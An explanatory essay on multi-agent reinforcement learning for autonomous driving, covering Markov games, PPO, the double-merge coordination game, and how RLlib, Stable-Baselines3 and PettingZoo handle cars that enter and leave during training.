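# Single-agent reinforcement learning libraries and multi-agent driving: what is missing, and which training paradigms fill the gap

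## Reinforcement learning with one car and with many

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. Researchers have applied it to board games, video games, robots and driving. Training for driving nearly always takes place in a simulator, because an untrained program's mistakes on a real road would do too much harm.

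Most reinforcement learning software trains one learner at a time, but a road has many drivers who react to one another. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020) argued in *SMARTS*, which introduced a driving simulator of that name, that sharing a road is a multi-agent problem and calls for methods in which many agents learn. RLlib, the library they used for their experiments, offered few such methods, so they supplied more algorithms themselves. Whether driving needs these methods depends largely on how the formal problem changes when a second learner is added.

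### One car learning alone

The learner is the *agent*, here usually one car. The *environment* is everything the agent does not control, including the road, the physics and the other vehicles. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes learning as a series of rounds. In each round, the agent observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives an immediate reward. The environment then moves to a new state, from which the next round starts.

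In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, for example, each car observed three consecutive frames. Each frame contained the car's speed, steering and distance from the lane centre, the relative position of its goal, the driving states of up to eight neighbouring vehicles, and a grey-scale picture of the scene from above. The car could keep its lane, slow down, turn left or turn right. Its reward was a weighted sum of terms for its own driving, its interactions with nearby vehicles, and key traffic events.

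The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting can have a large effect even within one manoeuvre. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that a merge takes about 250 time steps, assuming 400 metres of road, a speed of 16 metres per second and ten decisions a second. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of the merge counts for about 8% of its face value at the start.

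A reward function for driving is awkward to write by hand. If an accident happens with probability p and carries a penalty r, it lowers the return by p × r on average. When that product is small, a reckless policy that completes more manoeuvres can outscore a careful one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore point out that r must be much larger than 1/p. For an accident rate of one in a billion, the penalty must be well above a billion, and the return then varies so much between trials that learning from samples becomes impractical. They therefore took safety out of the learned part. A network chose the car's goal, and a conventional planner turned it into a trajectory under hard constraints.

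### Policy, critic and PPO

The *policy*, or actor, maps an agent's observations to its actions. It is usually a neural network, and in training it typically outputs a probability for each action, so the car sometimes takes actions that the policy currently gives a low probability. The *critic*, or value function, estimates the expected return from the current state. It is either a separate network or another output of the same one.

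Training uses the critic's value estimates to judge actions. Suppose the critic values the present state at 5. The car brakes, loses a little progress for a reward of −0.1, and arrives in a state that the critic values at 6. With γ = 0.99, the estimated return from braking is −0.1 + 0.99 × 6 = 5.84. This is 0.84 more than the critic's original estimate, and the difference is an estimate of the *advantage* of braking. Training makes actions with a positive advantage, such as braking here, more likely in similar states and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

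Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a recipe for doing this without overshooting. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out the loop:

1. Several copies of the current policy act in the environment for a fixed number of steps.
2. The critic's estimates turn the record into advantages.
3. The algorithm makes several passes over the record, adjusting both networks.
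4. The new policy goes back to collect fresh experience.

The danger lies in step 3. Repeated passes over one batch can push the policy far from the one that collected the data, and the data are then a poor guide. PPO tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and for each recorded action it maximises

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. If braking had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, the objective stops improving once the probability reaches 0.36. The minimum makes the limit one-sided: a change in the wrong direction still counts in full, so the optimiser always has reason to undo it.

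On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored each variant on a scale where 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective with no limit averaged −0.39, although the average was negative only because of one task, a running "half cheetah". PPO has since become one of the most popular algorithms of its type, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). It learns from a stream of observations, actions and rewards, and can be applied whether or not the environment contains other drivers.

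### From the Markov decision process to the Markov game

Reinforcement learning is based on the *Markov decision process*. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it by six items: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. The transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car reached that state.

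Drivers never see the whole state. The cars of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed only vehicles within 100 metres, and no sensor can detect which exit another driver means to take. A *partially observable* Markov decision process handles this by adding a set of observations and a rule for how likely each one is. The policy must then choose actions using the history of the agent's observations and actions. The three stacked frames in the SMARTS experiments are a simple form of history. One frame gives a neighbour's speed, and three show whether it is slowing down.

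In a *Markov game*, which game theorists call a stochastic game, several agents share one state. Garrido-Merchán compares this definition symbol by symbol with the single-agent one and finds two differences. A joint action, with one entry per agent, replaces the single action, and a list of rewards replaces the single reward.

| | One agent | Agents 1 to n |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | T(s′ \| s, a) | T(s′ \| s, a₁, …, aₙ) |
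| Reward | R(s, a, s′) | Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′) for each agent i |
| Observation, if partial | o | oᵢ for each agent i |

When agents observe only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, each agent's policy depends on its own history of observations and actions, and the environment determines whether an observation includes the other agents' actions.

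The change looks small on paper. On the road it means that a car can turn left twice from exactly the same state and complete a lane change once and a collision once, because the neighbour did something different. One can still write the problem from a single car's point of view by averaging over the others. If every other agent j follows a fixed policy πⱼ, then car i faces the transition rule

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ ∏ⱼ πⱼ(aⱼ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ)

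where the sum runs over everything the others might do and the product over all agents except i. Garrido-Merchán states the result exactly: with the others fixed, car i has an ordinary Markov decision process, and any single-agent method applies. The formula also shows the weak point. The other drivers' policies sit inside car i's transition rule, so if they are learning too, the rule keeps changing under car i, which is the problem of *non-stationarity*.

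Partial observation also causes more difficulty with two agents than with one. A lone agent can compress its history into a belief, a probability for each possible state of the world, without loss. A car that shares the road must also predict its neighbour's next move, which depends on observations that the neighbour has and the car does not. A belief about the world alone is therefore no longer enough, and Garrido-Merchán notes that in general no finite summary is.

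### Shared and conflicting interests

Markov games fall into three types according to how the agents' rewards relate to each other. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the usual definitions. In a *cooperative* setting, all agents share one reward. In a *competitive* setting, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In a *mixed-motive* (general-sum) setting, each agent has its own reward and has reasons both to cooperate and to compete.

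Whether agents share a reward determines what counts as success. If they share one, some joint policy is best for all of them, but if their rewards are separate, there may be no such policy. Theorists then look instead for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, and different agents may prefer different ones.

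Traffic mixes shared and individual interests. Every driver loses in a crash, but each has their own destination and schedule. The merge scenario in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (2024) has both elements. One car drives on a main road while another must join from a side road before it reaches an obstacle. Both cars need the merge to be safe, and the first to cross the finish line gets a bonus.

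Schmidt, Brosig and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue instead that shared goals describe autonomous mobility better than competitive ones do. Their example is that every agent should reach its destination unharmed. Shared goals suit a fleet under one operator, which can give all its cars the same reward. They suit public roads less well, because the cars have separate owners, and even in the example each agent has its own destination. However, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, observe that most work has trained from the viewpoint of the individual vehicle, which leads to self-centred and possibly aggressive driving. A designer can treat traffic as mixed-motive without rewarding selfishness, for example by including in each car's reward a term for the delay it causes others.

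### What a library supplies and what a simulator supplies

Training uses two kinds of software. A reinforcement learning *library* implements algorithms such as PPO, gathers experience (often from many processes in parallel), and updates the networks. A *simulator* models the road map, vehicle physics, sensors and traffic, and provides the raw signals from which a researcher builds the reward.

The library and the simulator usually communicate through a small interface in the style of OpenAI Gym, a widely used standard. The library passes an action to a function named "step", which returns the next observation and a reward. With several cars, the library has to pass one action per car, and the function has to return an observation and a reward for each.

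SMARTS, for example, has many parts behind that call. It uses the Bullet engine for physics and the traffic simulator SUMO for *background traffic*, the vehicles that are not learning. The algorithms come from the libraries RLlib, PyMARL and MAlib.

Simulators differ mainly in what they use computation for. Zhang and colleagues describe a hard trade-off between fidelity and speed. CARLA renders three-dimensional streets with weather, cameras and lidar. MetaDrive runs faster by leaving out fine visual detail, while SUMO simulates traffic on large road networks and represents it only with high-level states. Less detailed simulators are often enough for research on interaction, because the hard part of a merge is predicting what the other car will do, and positions and speeds provide most of the available evidence about that.

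### The double merge

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the *double merge* as a test case, and other researchers have since used it too. Cars enter a shared stretch of road from the left and the right, and some must cross to the opposite side before the road splits again. A car that fails to cross in time either leaves by the wrong road or stops before the split to wait for a gap. Zhou and colleagues point to video of a real self-driving car stuck in that position.

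When cars have to weave through each other to cross, each driver must judge whether another car will let them in or is moving into their lane, so that the two can trade places. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave their agent three options for a lane change: "go", "stay", or "push", which meant driving on the lane marking to claim the space. The agent also labelled every nearby vehicle as one to give way to, go ahead of, or keep clear of. They trained it in a simulator with proprietary software and presented the result as a demonstration, without comparing it against other methods, so the work makes a better case for the problem than for the solution.

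A game in which two cars each make one decision illustrates the core difficulty. Cars A and B need the same gap, and each chooses Go or Yield at the same moment, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists car A's payoff first.

| | B: Go | B: Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Go** | −10, −10 | 4, 2 |
| **A: Yield** | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |

If one car goes and the other yields, both get through, and the leader does a little better than the follower. If both yield, they lose time. If both go, they crash. The numbers are illustrative, and only the order of the outcomes matters.

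If car B yields, car A earns 4 by going and 0 by yielding. If B goes, A earns −10 by going, because the cars crash, and 2 by yielding. A's best move is therefore always the opposite of B's, and the same holds for B. The game has two good outcomes, (Go, Yield) and (Yield, Go), and both are Nash equilibria. Neither car can bring one about alone, because the result of going depends on whether the other car yields.

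Guessing what the other car will do does not help much. Let q be the probability that B yields. A averages 14q − 10 by going and 2 − 2q by yielding, so going is better only when q is above three quarters. A car that knows nothing about its neighbour and assumes even odds should yield. If both cars reason this way, both stop and earn nothing, though either would have done better by going while the other yielded. In a third equilibrium, each car yields with probability three quarters. This produces a standstill in 9 cases out of 16 and a crash in 1 out of 16. Each car averages 0.5, a quarter of what the follower gets in either good outcome.

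*A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* (Merrick and Shafi, 2013) describes this structure as the game of Leader, and one of its examples is two drivers about to merge from two lanes into one. Leader resembles the better-known game of Chicken, but in Chicken a player who swerves alone does worse than if both had swerved, whereas in Leader a driver who follows does better than if both had waited. Both drivers therefore prefer that one of them goes, and disagree only about who.

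*Classification by decomposition* (Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues, 2021) splits symmetric two-by-two games into a part where both players receive the same payoff and a part that sums to zero, which measures their disagreement. In the merge, (4, 2) becomes (3, 3) plus (1, −1), and (2, 4) becomes (3, 3) plus (−1, 1). The crash and the standstill involve no disagreement. The common part ranges from −10 to 3, while the disagreement is at most one point either way, so Schmidt and colleagues have a fair case that shared goals dominate in a game like this.

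Even without conflicting interests, the cars can still fail to coordinate. If each car receives the average of the two rewards, the game becomes fully cooperative, but two joint actions tie for best at 3 each. If A plays its half of one and B its half of the other, the result is still a crash or a standstill. Garrido-Merchán notes that a central controller solves such a game at once, whereas agents that act separately need a common way to break the tie, such as a convention or a shared random signal. On real roads, drivers break the tie with priority rules, order of arrival and headlight flashes. A single coin toss that both cars could see would also work, giving each car an average reward of 3 with no crashes.

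The matrix leaves out time. In a real double merge, the cars choose actions about ten times a second and observe each other between choices. A car can edge towards the marking, see whether its neighbour slows, and pull back if it does not. The cars can therefore settle who goes first through their movements, provided that each has learned to interpret the other's movements as intended.

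## What single-agent training code assumes, and where traffic breaks it

Zhou and colleagues ran their driving experiments on RLlib because it can gather experience from many simulations in parallel, but they called its support for multi-agent learning "highly limited", since its developers had concentrated on single-agent algorithms. They meant that it lacked algorithms in which cars use information about one another while they learn. A library's training loop may also mishandle traffic, because cars arrive, earn rewards and leave at different times. Problems with the loop tend to appear sooner than those caused by missing algorithms, but most are easy to fix.

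### Five claims behind the complaint

The case for multi-agent libraries rests on five claims, which Zhou and colleagues make in different parts of their paper.

| Claim | Evidence under the heading |
|---|---|
| 1. Driving among other road users is a multi-agent problem. | *One shared policy trained at very large scale* |
| 2. Single-agent methods treat other learners as scenery. | *Independent learning and shared parameters* |
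| 3. This harms learning. | *Independent learning and shared parameters*; *Comparisons of the paradigms in simulated traffic* |
| 4. Sharing information between cars in training helps. | *Centralised training with decentralised execution*; *Networked agents*; *Comparisons of the paradigms in simulated traffic* |
| 5. Researchers therefore need libraries that contain such algorithms. | *What the libraries offer now*; *One shared policy trained at very large scale* |

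Zhou and colleagues cite 2018 crash figures from California to show that interaction is a hard part of driving. Rear-end collisions made up 57% of the crashes involving autonomous cars and sideswipes another 29%, and in all of these another car ran into the autonomous one. They blame over-cautious software that slows down and waits when traffic gets complicated. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because they don't include how often human drivers suffer the same collisions. *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020) reaches a similar view by experiment. Its simulated cars had a sparse lidar and earned reward for reaching their destinations quickly without colliding. The paper concludes that dense interaction and sensor noise are critical in any simulator meant to teach human-like road rules.

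One car could learn to drive in traffic with only recorded or scripted vehicles around it, but Zhou and colleagues argue against both options. Recorded vehicles cannot react when the learning car does something the car it replaced did not. Scripted vehicles do react, but in the simulators of the time they followed rules too simple and rigid to resemble real drivers.

Claim 2 is true by construction, because the single-car transition rule includes the other drivers' policies. How much harm this causes is an empirical question, and Zhou and colleagues say only that a solution found by a lone learner "will likely suffer from non-stationarity". Claim 5 holds only if the harm is more than slight. If ordinary PPO drives well after training on enough simulated traffic, researchers don't need the extra algorithms, only a training loop that records each car's experience correctly.

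### The SMARTS platform and its levels

The conference version of the paper describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which cars need realistic traffic to learn interaction, but realistic traffic requires cars that have already learned it. Zhou and colleagues hoped to solve this by gradually building up a collection of driving policies, the *Social Agent Zoo* in SMARTS, to which outside researchers can contribute. Some policies come from self-play or from training a varied population of policies, others from real driving data or hand-written rules. Each new generation of cars trains among the earlier ones and can then join the collection.

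Running a neural network for every car in a city would take too much computation, so SMARTS does it only in regions of interest, called *bubbles*, such as the area around a double merge. Outside a bubble, the traffic simulator SUMO moves vehicles by simple rules and models them as plain rectangles. When a vehicle crosses the bubble's edge, SMARTS builds a physical model and sensors for it, starts an agent from the zoo in a separate process, and gives that agent control. Researchers can also choose to record a learning car's experience only inside bubbles, so that its record starts when it enters and stops when it leaves.

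Zhou and colleagues also proposed a scale of "multi-agent learning levels", which they modelled on the familiar levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the car does | In the double merge |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Follows rules and does not learn | Improves only when engineers edit the rules |
| M1 | Learns, without coordinating with other learners | Picks up implicitly how others react to it |
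| M2 | Learns to model other road users, with no exchange of information between learners | Estimates how likely a neighbour is to yield from its last few seconds of driving |
| M3 | Exchanges information with other learners in training, then acts alone | Learns that some of the others will leave a gap |
| M4 | Learns with its local group towards an equilibrium | Weaves smoothly through cars from the other side |
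| M5 | Learns the wider effects of its actions on traffic | Avoids a lane change that would jam the motorway |

By their account, driving research in 2020 was mostly at M0, with a few attempts at M1 and M2. Work at M3 to M5 was more common in traffic management, where simulators had existed for about twenty years. M1 to M3 differ in how much a car learns about and from the others, whereas M4 and M5 describe the outcome the designer wants, so the scale is not strictly a progression. The definitions allow cars trained by an M1 method to weave smoothly, as at M4. Ranking M3 below M4 therefore assumes that claim 4 is true.

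### Four paradigms and their algorithms

The algorithms in SMARTS fall into four families, according to what the cars share. Stars mark the ones that Zhou and colleagues implemented themselves.

| Paradigm | What the cars share | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Fully centralised | One controller decides for all cars | BiCNet\*, CommNet\* |
| Fully decentralised | No information; the cars may have separate networks, one common network, or one per group | Independent Q-learning, independent policy gradient, independent actor-critic, PR2, ROMMEO, supervised opponent modelling |
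| CTDE | Information from all cars in training; each car then decides alone | Centralised V, MAAC\*, MADDPG, MF-AC/Q\*, COMA, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAVEN, Q-DPP\* |
| Networked agents | Information from neighbours on a communication graph | Networked Fitted-Q\* |

Nine of these 19 algorithms ran on RLlib, and four of the nine carry a star. RLlib users could run the other five without the new code: three kinds of independent learning, plus Centralised V and MADDPG, which both use a critic with information about other cars. "Highly limited" is therefore a fair description of the range, but RLlib did have some centralised critics. MADDPG came out ahead in most of Zhou and colleagues' tests.

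It is debatable whether parameter sharing counts as fully decentralised. Zhou and colleagues say it does because each car acts on its own observation. But the cars share one network that learns from all their experience, which must be collected centrally, so training is no more decentralised than in CTDE.

Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) noted in *PettingZoo* that RLlib could already pass observations and actions as dictionaries with one entry per agent. However, it had no separate way to pass the global observation that a central critic needs, and changes in the number of agents were awkward for the learning code. In the conference version, Terry, Black and colleagues (2021) counted 669 software packages that depended on the single-agent Gym interface, compared with five multi-agent libraries with large user bases.

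### Seven assumptions in one loop

Many PPO programs follow OpenAI's reference version, which ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) takes apart piece by piece. The program runs several copies of the environment side by side. For one copy, the loop comes down to this:

```
1  obs = env.reset()
2  repeat until training ends:
3      for step in 1 ... M:
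4          action, value = policy(obs), critic(obs)
5          next_obs, reward, done = env.step(action)
6          buffer.add(obs, action, reward, value, done)
7          obs = next_obs      # after "done", a new episode has begun
8      advantages = estimate(buffer)
9      update policy and critic on the buffer
```

The environment restarts itself when an episode ends, so the loop can pause after any number of steps and learn from unfinished episodes. With two copies of the environment and M = 100, PPO would train on the first 100 steps from each copy and then continue from step 101.

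Line 4 turns one observation into one action, but a junction with twelve cars needs twelve of each. The cars are supposed to move at the same moment, but most programs update them one after another, and Terry and colleagues describe a problem this can cause. When two agents try to enter the same square, the one that comes first in the list gets it, and the other has acted on an observation that was already out of date. A carelessly written driving simulator could likewise give a gap in traffic to whichever car has the lower number, and the policy would then learn a priority rule that real roads don't have.

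The buffer in line 6 also has a fixed shape, with one row per environment copy and one column per step, which suits a *fixed number of agents*. In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) simulate traffic that can contain more than 40 vehicles. In their notation, the set 𝓔ₜ of cars present at step t and its size kₜ both change as cars enter and finish.

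Line 5 returns a single "done", so the episode ends for all agents at once. The sample loop in Farama Foundation's *The Multi-Agent setting*, a guide to a driving simulator called highway-env, controls two vehicles but also uses a single flag. SMARTS's *Environment*, a page of the simulator's documentation, describes an episode that this loop could not handle. Two cars start together and finish after 10 and 20 seconds, and a third drives from second 31 to second 40. Between seconds 21 and 30 the episode continues with no learning car on the road. The simulator returns an empty dictionary during that time, so a single-agent loop would have no input for its policy.

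The code also has *one reward stream*. In SMARTS, each step returns one reward per car by default, and a setting can change this to one reward for the whole environment. Even when each agent gets its own reward, that reward can fail to reflect what the agent did. Terry and colleagues found an example in a well-known test environment in which eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders. The evaders moved at random after the pursuers but before the program checked for captures, so a correct encirclement sometimes earned nothing. Swapping two lines of code raised the learned policy's reward by up to 22%.

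In line 8 the program computes *advantages per environment*. It works backwards along each row of the buffer, usually with a method called generalised advantage estimation:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

advantageₜ = δₜ + γλ · advantageₜ₊₁

Here V(oₜ) is the critic's value for the observation at step t, and δₜ is the one-step estimate from the braking example, where it came to 0.84. λ, often 0.95, controls how strongly later values of δ count towards earlier actions. At a "done", the next value and the next advantage both drop out. The calculation is correct only if neighbouring entries in a row belong to the same driver or a "done" separates them.

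Line 4 contains two more assumptions. *The critic receives only the actor's input*, although in a simulator it could have information about every car. The loop also has *no channel for messages*, so the policy can neither send messages to neighbours nor receive them.

### A car leaves the junction

Suppose a program reserves one buffer row for each car the junction can hold. Car A waits its turn, crosses, and leaves at step 3 with a reward of 10 for reaching its goal. Car C then enters, takes over the free row, and crashes at step 6. The table shows this row with γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95, and invented rewards and values.

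| Step | Car | Reward | Critic's value | Advantage, A's exit marked | Advantage, A's exit not marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.1 | 7 | 2.5 | −4.6 |
| 2 | A | −0.1 | 8 | 1.8 | −5.8 |
| 3 | A | 10 | 9 | 1.0 | −7.0 |
| 4 | C | −0.1 | 5 | −13.7 | −13.7 |
| 5 | C | −0.1 | 4 | −13.4 | −13.4 |
| 6 | C | −10 | 2 | −12.0 | −12.0 |

If the program records an end when A exits, A's three actions have positive advantages, because the crossing went slightly better than the critic predicted. If it records an end only when the whole junction has emptied, the calculation carries C's crash back into A's crossing. The advantage of A's last action then drops from 1.0 to −7.0, although A drove well and left before the crash. PPO programs commonly subtract the batch's average advantage before updating, but in a large batch of ordinary driving that average is near zero, so the update would still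 make a good crossing less likely.

Ending the episode for everyone when A leaves causes a different error. Car B is still waiting at the line. The critic's value estimate for B is 6 now and 6.2 one step later, and the reward for waiting that step is −0.1. The one-step advantage estimate should be −0.1 + 0.99 × 6.2 − 6 = 0.04, so waiting was about as good as expected. A false "done" removes the 0.99 × 6.2 term, and the estimate becomes −0.1 − 6 = −6.1. Over many episodes, this error trains the policy not to wait while another car clears the junction. The restart also prevents B from crossing.

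With a pooled reward, B would receive 9.9 at step 3 (A's arrival bonus minus B's delay penalty), whatever action B took at that step.

Filling the rest of A's row with blank observations is safer, but it wastes space and can still distort the estimates. If A leaves at step 60 of a 500-step episode, 88% of its row contains no driving, and unless the program skips those entries, most of what PPO trains on from that row is actions that had no effect. The critic also has to learn that a blank observation has zero value. While it still values a blank at 4, A's final one-step estimate is 10 + 0.99 × 4 − 9 = 4.96 instead of 1.

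### What an adapter can repair

An adapter is a layer of code between the simulator and the library. It rearranges the data without changing the learning algorithm, and it can correct every error in A's and B's records.

The most common adapter presents each car to the library as a separate environment. A single-agent library already handles N copies of an environment, so K junctions with H cars each can be treated as N = K × H copies. ICLR Blog Track explains that PPO then controls all the players at once and learns by self-play against its current policy. The copies in a single-agent program are usually independent of one another, but sixteen cars in one traffic jam are not, so their records contain less information than those of sixteen cars at sixteen junctions.

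This trick still needs a constant number of cars. Farama Foundation's *SB3*, a tutorial on training with the single-agent library Stable-Baselines3, uses a wrapper named "black death", which gives departed agents blank observations instead of removing them. This is wasteful, but it leaves the PPO code unchanged.

RLlib takes the other route and lets the set of agents change. Its current interface, according to Ray's *Multi-agent environments* (Ray is the project to which RLlib belongs), keeps a separate dictionary for observations, rewards and end flags, each with one entry per agent. The agents named in the observation dictionary are the ones that act next. An end flag can apply to A alone, and a special entry called `__all__` ends the episode for everyone. A program can then store one record per car, from its arrival to its departure. Peng and colleagues define a car's return over the same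 span:

Rᵢ = Σ γ^(t − tᵢˢ) · rᵢ,ₜ, summed from t = tᵢˢ to t = tᵢᵉ

where car i enters at step tᵢˢ and finishes at step tᵢᵉ. Discounting starts at the car's own arrival, so a car that enters at step 300 does not find its rewards shrunk to almost nothing.

Small errors in such an adapter can defeat its purpose. Huawei's *Source code for smarts.env.rllib_hiway_env* contains the layer that connects SMARTS to RLlib. RLlib needs a last observation from a car at the step when it finishes, and no actions from it afterwards. The SMARTS code handles this by passing on observations only for cars that have just sent an action, and it checks that the two lists match. This works for cars that leave, but a car that enters later has not yet sent an action, so as the code stands its first observation never reaches RLlib, and RLlib has no record of the car. The third car in the documentation's timetable therefore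 could not take part in training through this route.

### What needs a different network or algorithm

A central critic is the first missing component that rearranging data cannot provide. *BenchMARL* (2023), a benchmark of multi-agent algorithms, lists two versions of PPO, of which MAPPO has a critic with full observability and IPPO does not. In traffic, the size of a central critic's input changes whenever a car enters or leaves. The simple solution is to reserve space for the largest possible number of cars and fill the unused space with a fixed placeholder, called an *absorbing state*. At a junction with room for 40 cars and 12 present, placeholders make up 70% of the input.

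Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how placeholders affect learning on a toy task. A network had to compute the average of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with zeros in the unused places. An ordinary fully connected network took longer to learn when the count of real numbers varied more, because it then met more placeholders. A network with *attention*, which weighs a list of items of any length, learned faster and was less affected by the variation. A placeholder of 0.4 worked badly because the network could not distinguish it from a real number. Traffic carries a similar risk. If a row of zeros marks an absent car but can also describe a stationary car at the origin of the map, the critic cannot distinguish the two.

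Masks can address this problem within the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) gives its network a mask that marks the valid entries in the padded observation, and the attention layers ignore the rest. This requires more than an adapter but not a new algorithm, since the learning rule can stay the same. Masks also help an ordinary policy whose observation lists a changing number of neighbours.

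Shared rewards raise a problem that masks do not solve. Suppose a fleet operator rewards all its cars for the total flow through a junction. Car A pulls aside to let five others pass and then leaves by a side road. The others' rewards arrive after A's record has ended, so A learns nothing from having pulled aside. Cohen and colleagues call this *posthumous credit assignment*. An absorbing state lets the later rewards count toward A's return, but it looks the same whether the team goes on to do well or badly, so the critic must predict many different outcomes from the same input. Their method, MA-POCA, applies attention to the agents that are still active and lets the critic estimate the group's future reward directly. It clearly beat the standard methods on two tasks in which agents appear or vanish mid-episode, though neither involved driving.

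Peng and colleagues point out that cars with separate owners mostly avoid this difficulty because they have no team reward to divide up. They still want each car to give some weight to its neighbours' rewards, so they average the rewards of all cars within a fixed radius. The cars within that radius change at every step, and the algorithm needs a second critic to predict the average. RLlib offers a simpler kind of grouping, which algorithms such as QMIX require. According to Ray, it turns several agents into one, adds up their rewards, and requires all members to act at the same time. Cars that leave a junction one by one cannot meet that condition without padding.

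To exchange messages, cars need a policy with a new output that produces them and a new input that receives them, along with a rule for which cars can receive each other's messages. An adapter could carry messages between cars, but cars trained with the loop above would not learn what to put in them.

Non-stationarity remains even when every record in the buffer is correct. PPO's clipping in line 9 limits how far a car's own policy moves, but the objective does not limit changes in the other cars' policies. If all the cars update at the same time, car B's advantages are based on how the others drove at the junction before the update.

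## What the libraries offer now

In 2026, a researcher who wants to train many cars can use either a general library built for a single learner or one of several libraries built for many learners. The libraries differ in how much of the record-keeping they handle and in whether they include the algorithms that Zhou and colleagues found missing in 2020.

### Stable-Baselines3 and its wrappers

Stable-Baselines3 is a set of single-agent algorithms written in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks. Its developers still maintain it and released version 2.9.0 in June 2026, but no release since August 2023 has added a multi-agent algorithm (*Changelog*, 2026). Stable-Baselines3's *RL Algorithms* lists PPO and more than a dozen other methods, all for a single learner. PettingZoo's *Stable-Baselines3 Tutorial* shows how to work around this but warns that the method is only a demonstration.

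The workaround for multi-agent driving is an adapter that presents each car as a separate environment. The adapter uses the *vectorised environment*, a feature meant for speed. It takes a list of n actions and returns n observations, n rewards and n end flags (Stable-Baselines3, *Vectorized Environments*).

The Farama Foundation does this for a game in which characters can die, using a package of wrappers called SuperSuit. One wrapper fills in for dead characters, a second turns each character into a row, and a third stacks eight copies of the game. The same wrappers would turn a junction with room for 12 cars into 96 rows. Stable-Baselines3's PPO collects 2,048 steps per row by default, so it would gather 196,608 car-steps before its first update. A researcher would probably want to lower that default.

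The number of rows has to stay constant because the library fixes the shape of its buffer before training starts. At every step it sends 96 actions and must receive 96 observations. If the wrapper drops car 7 when it leaves, the list is one entry short. If the wrapper also moves the other cars up to close the gap, car 8's record is joined to car 7's, as car C's was to car A's at the junction. The "black death" wrapper avoids both errors with its blank observations. The second wrapper in the chain accepts a varying number of agents only when black death is on.

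One shared network also has to handle different kinds of vehicle. PettingZoo's *Supersuit Wrappers* describes a wrapper that adds to each agent's observation either the agent's identity or only its type. Given only the type, the network could learn to brake earlier whenever it controls a truck, without learning separate behavior for each truck.

The method supports only parameter sharing. The critic still receives only the actor's input, and cars with separate networks would need a different training loop. The wrappers' future is also uncertain. According to PyPI's *SuperSuit* page, the developers have only maintained the package since August 2025, until they can move its functions into PettingZoo.

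### PettingZoo's turn-by-turn interface

PettingZoo contains no learning algorithms. It is a standard interface between multi-agent environments and learning code, and it comes with a collection of more than 50 environments. Its main interface gives agents turns:

```
for agent in env.agent_iter():
    obs, reward, termination, truncation, info = env.last()
    env.step(policy(obs))
```

The loop picks an agent, gives it a current observation and the reward it has collected since its last turn, and carries out its action before moving to the next agent. "Termination" means the agent has finished, and "truncation" means a time limit stopped it.

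Terry and colleagues designed this interface to prevent the two errors described earlier. When two agents want the same square, the second observes the first one's move before choosing, so it no longer acts on an outdated observation. A programmer can also inspect the rewards after every move and check which move produced which reward, which makes mistakes like the one with the pursuers and evaders easier to find.

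In PettingZoo, agents can join and leave an environment. According to its *Basic Usage*, a finished agent gets one last turn, in which its action must be empty, and then leaves the list of agents. A new agent joins when the environment adds it to that list.

Taking turns suits board games better than roads, because cars move at the same time. A traffic environment with a turn-based interface has to store each car's choice and move the vehicles only after the last car has chosen. If 40 cars each make ten decisions a second, it needs 400 calls per simulated second. PettingZoo therefore also has a parallel interface, in which all agents act in one call. The Farama Foundation's example trains through the parallel interface and uses the turn-based one only to test the result. The parallel interface is faster, but it leaves the order of events inside a step to the simulator's author, so the errors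 that turns were meant to expose can return.

### RLlib's agents, policies and groups

In RLlib, only the agents in the observation dictionary act next, but the reward and end dictionaries can include any agent at any step. If a car hits another that is not due to act, the second car can still receive its penalty and end flag. A traffic light can also be an agent that acts every few seconds while cars act ten times a second.

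A simulation has to declare the name of every agent that might appear in an episode. If 300 cars pass through a junction and each keeps its own name, the list has 300 entries, even if no more than 12 cars are ever there at the same time.

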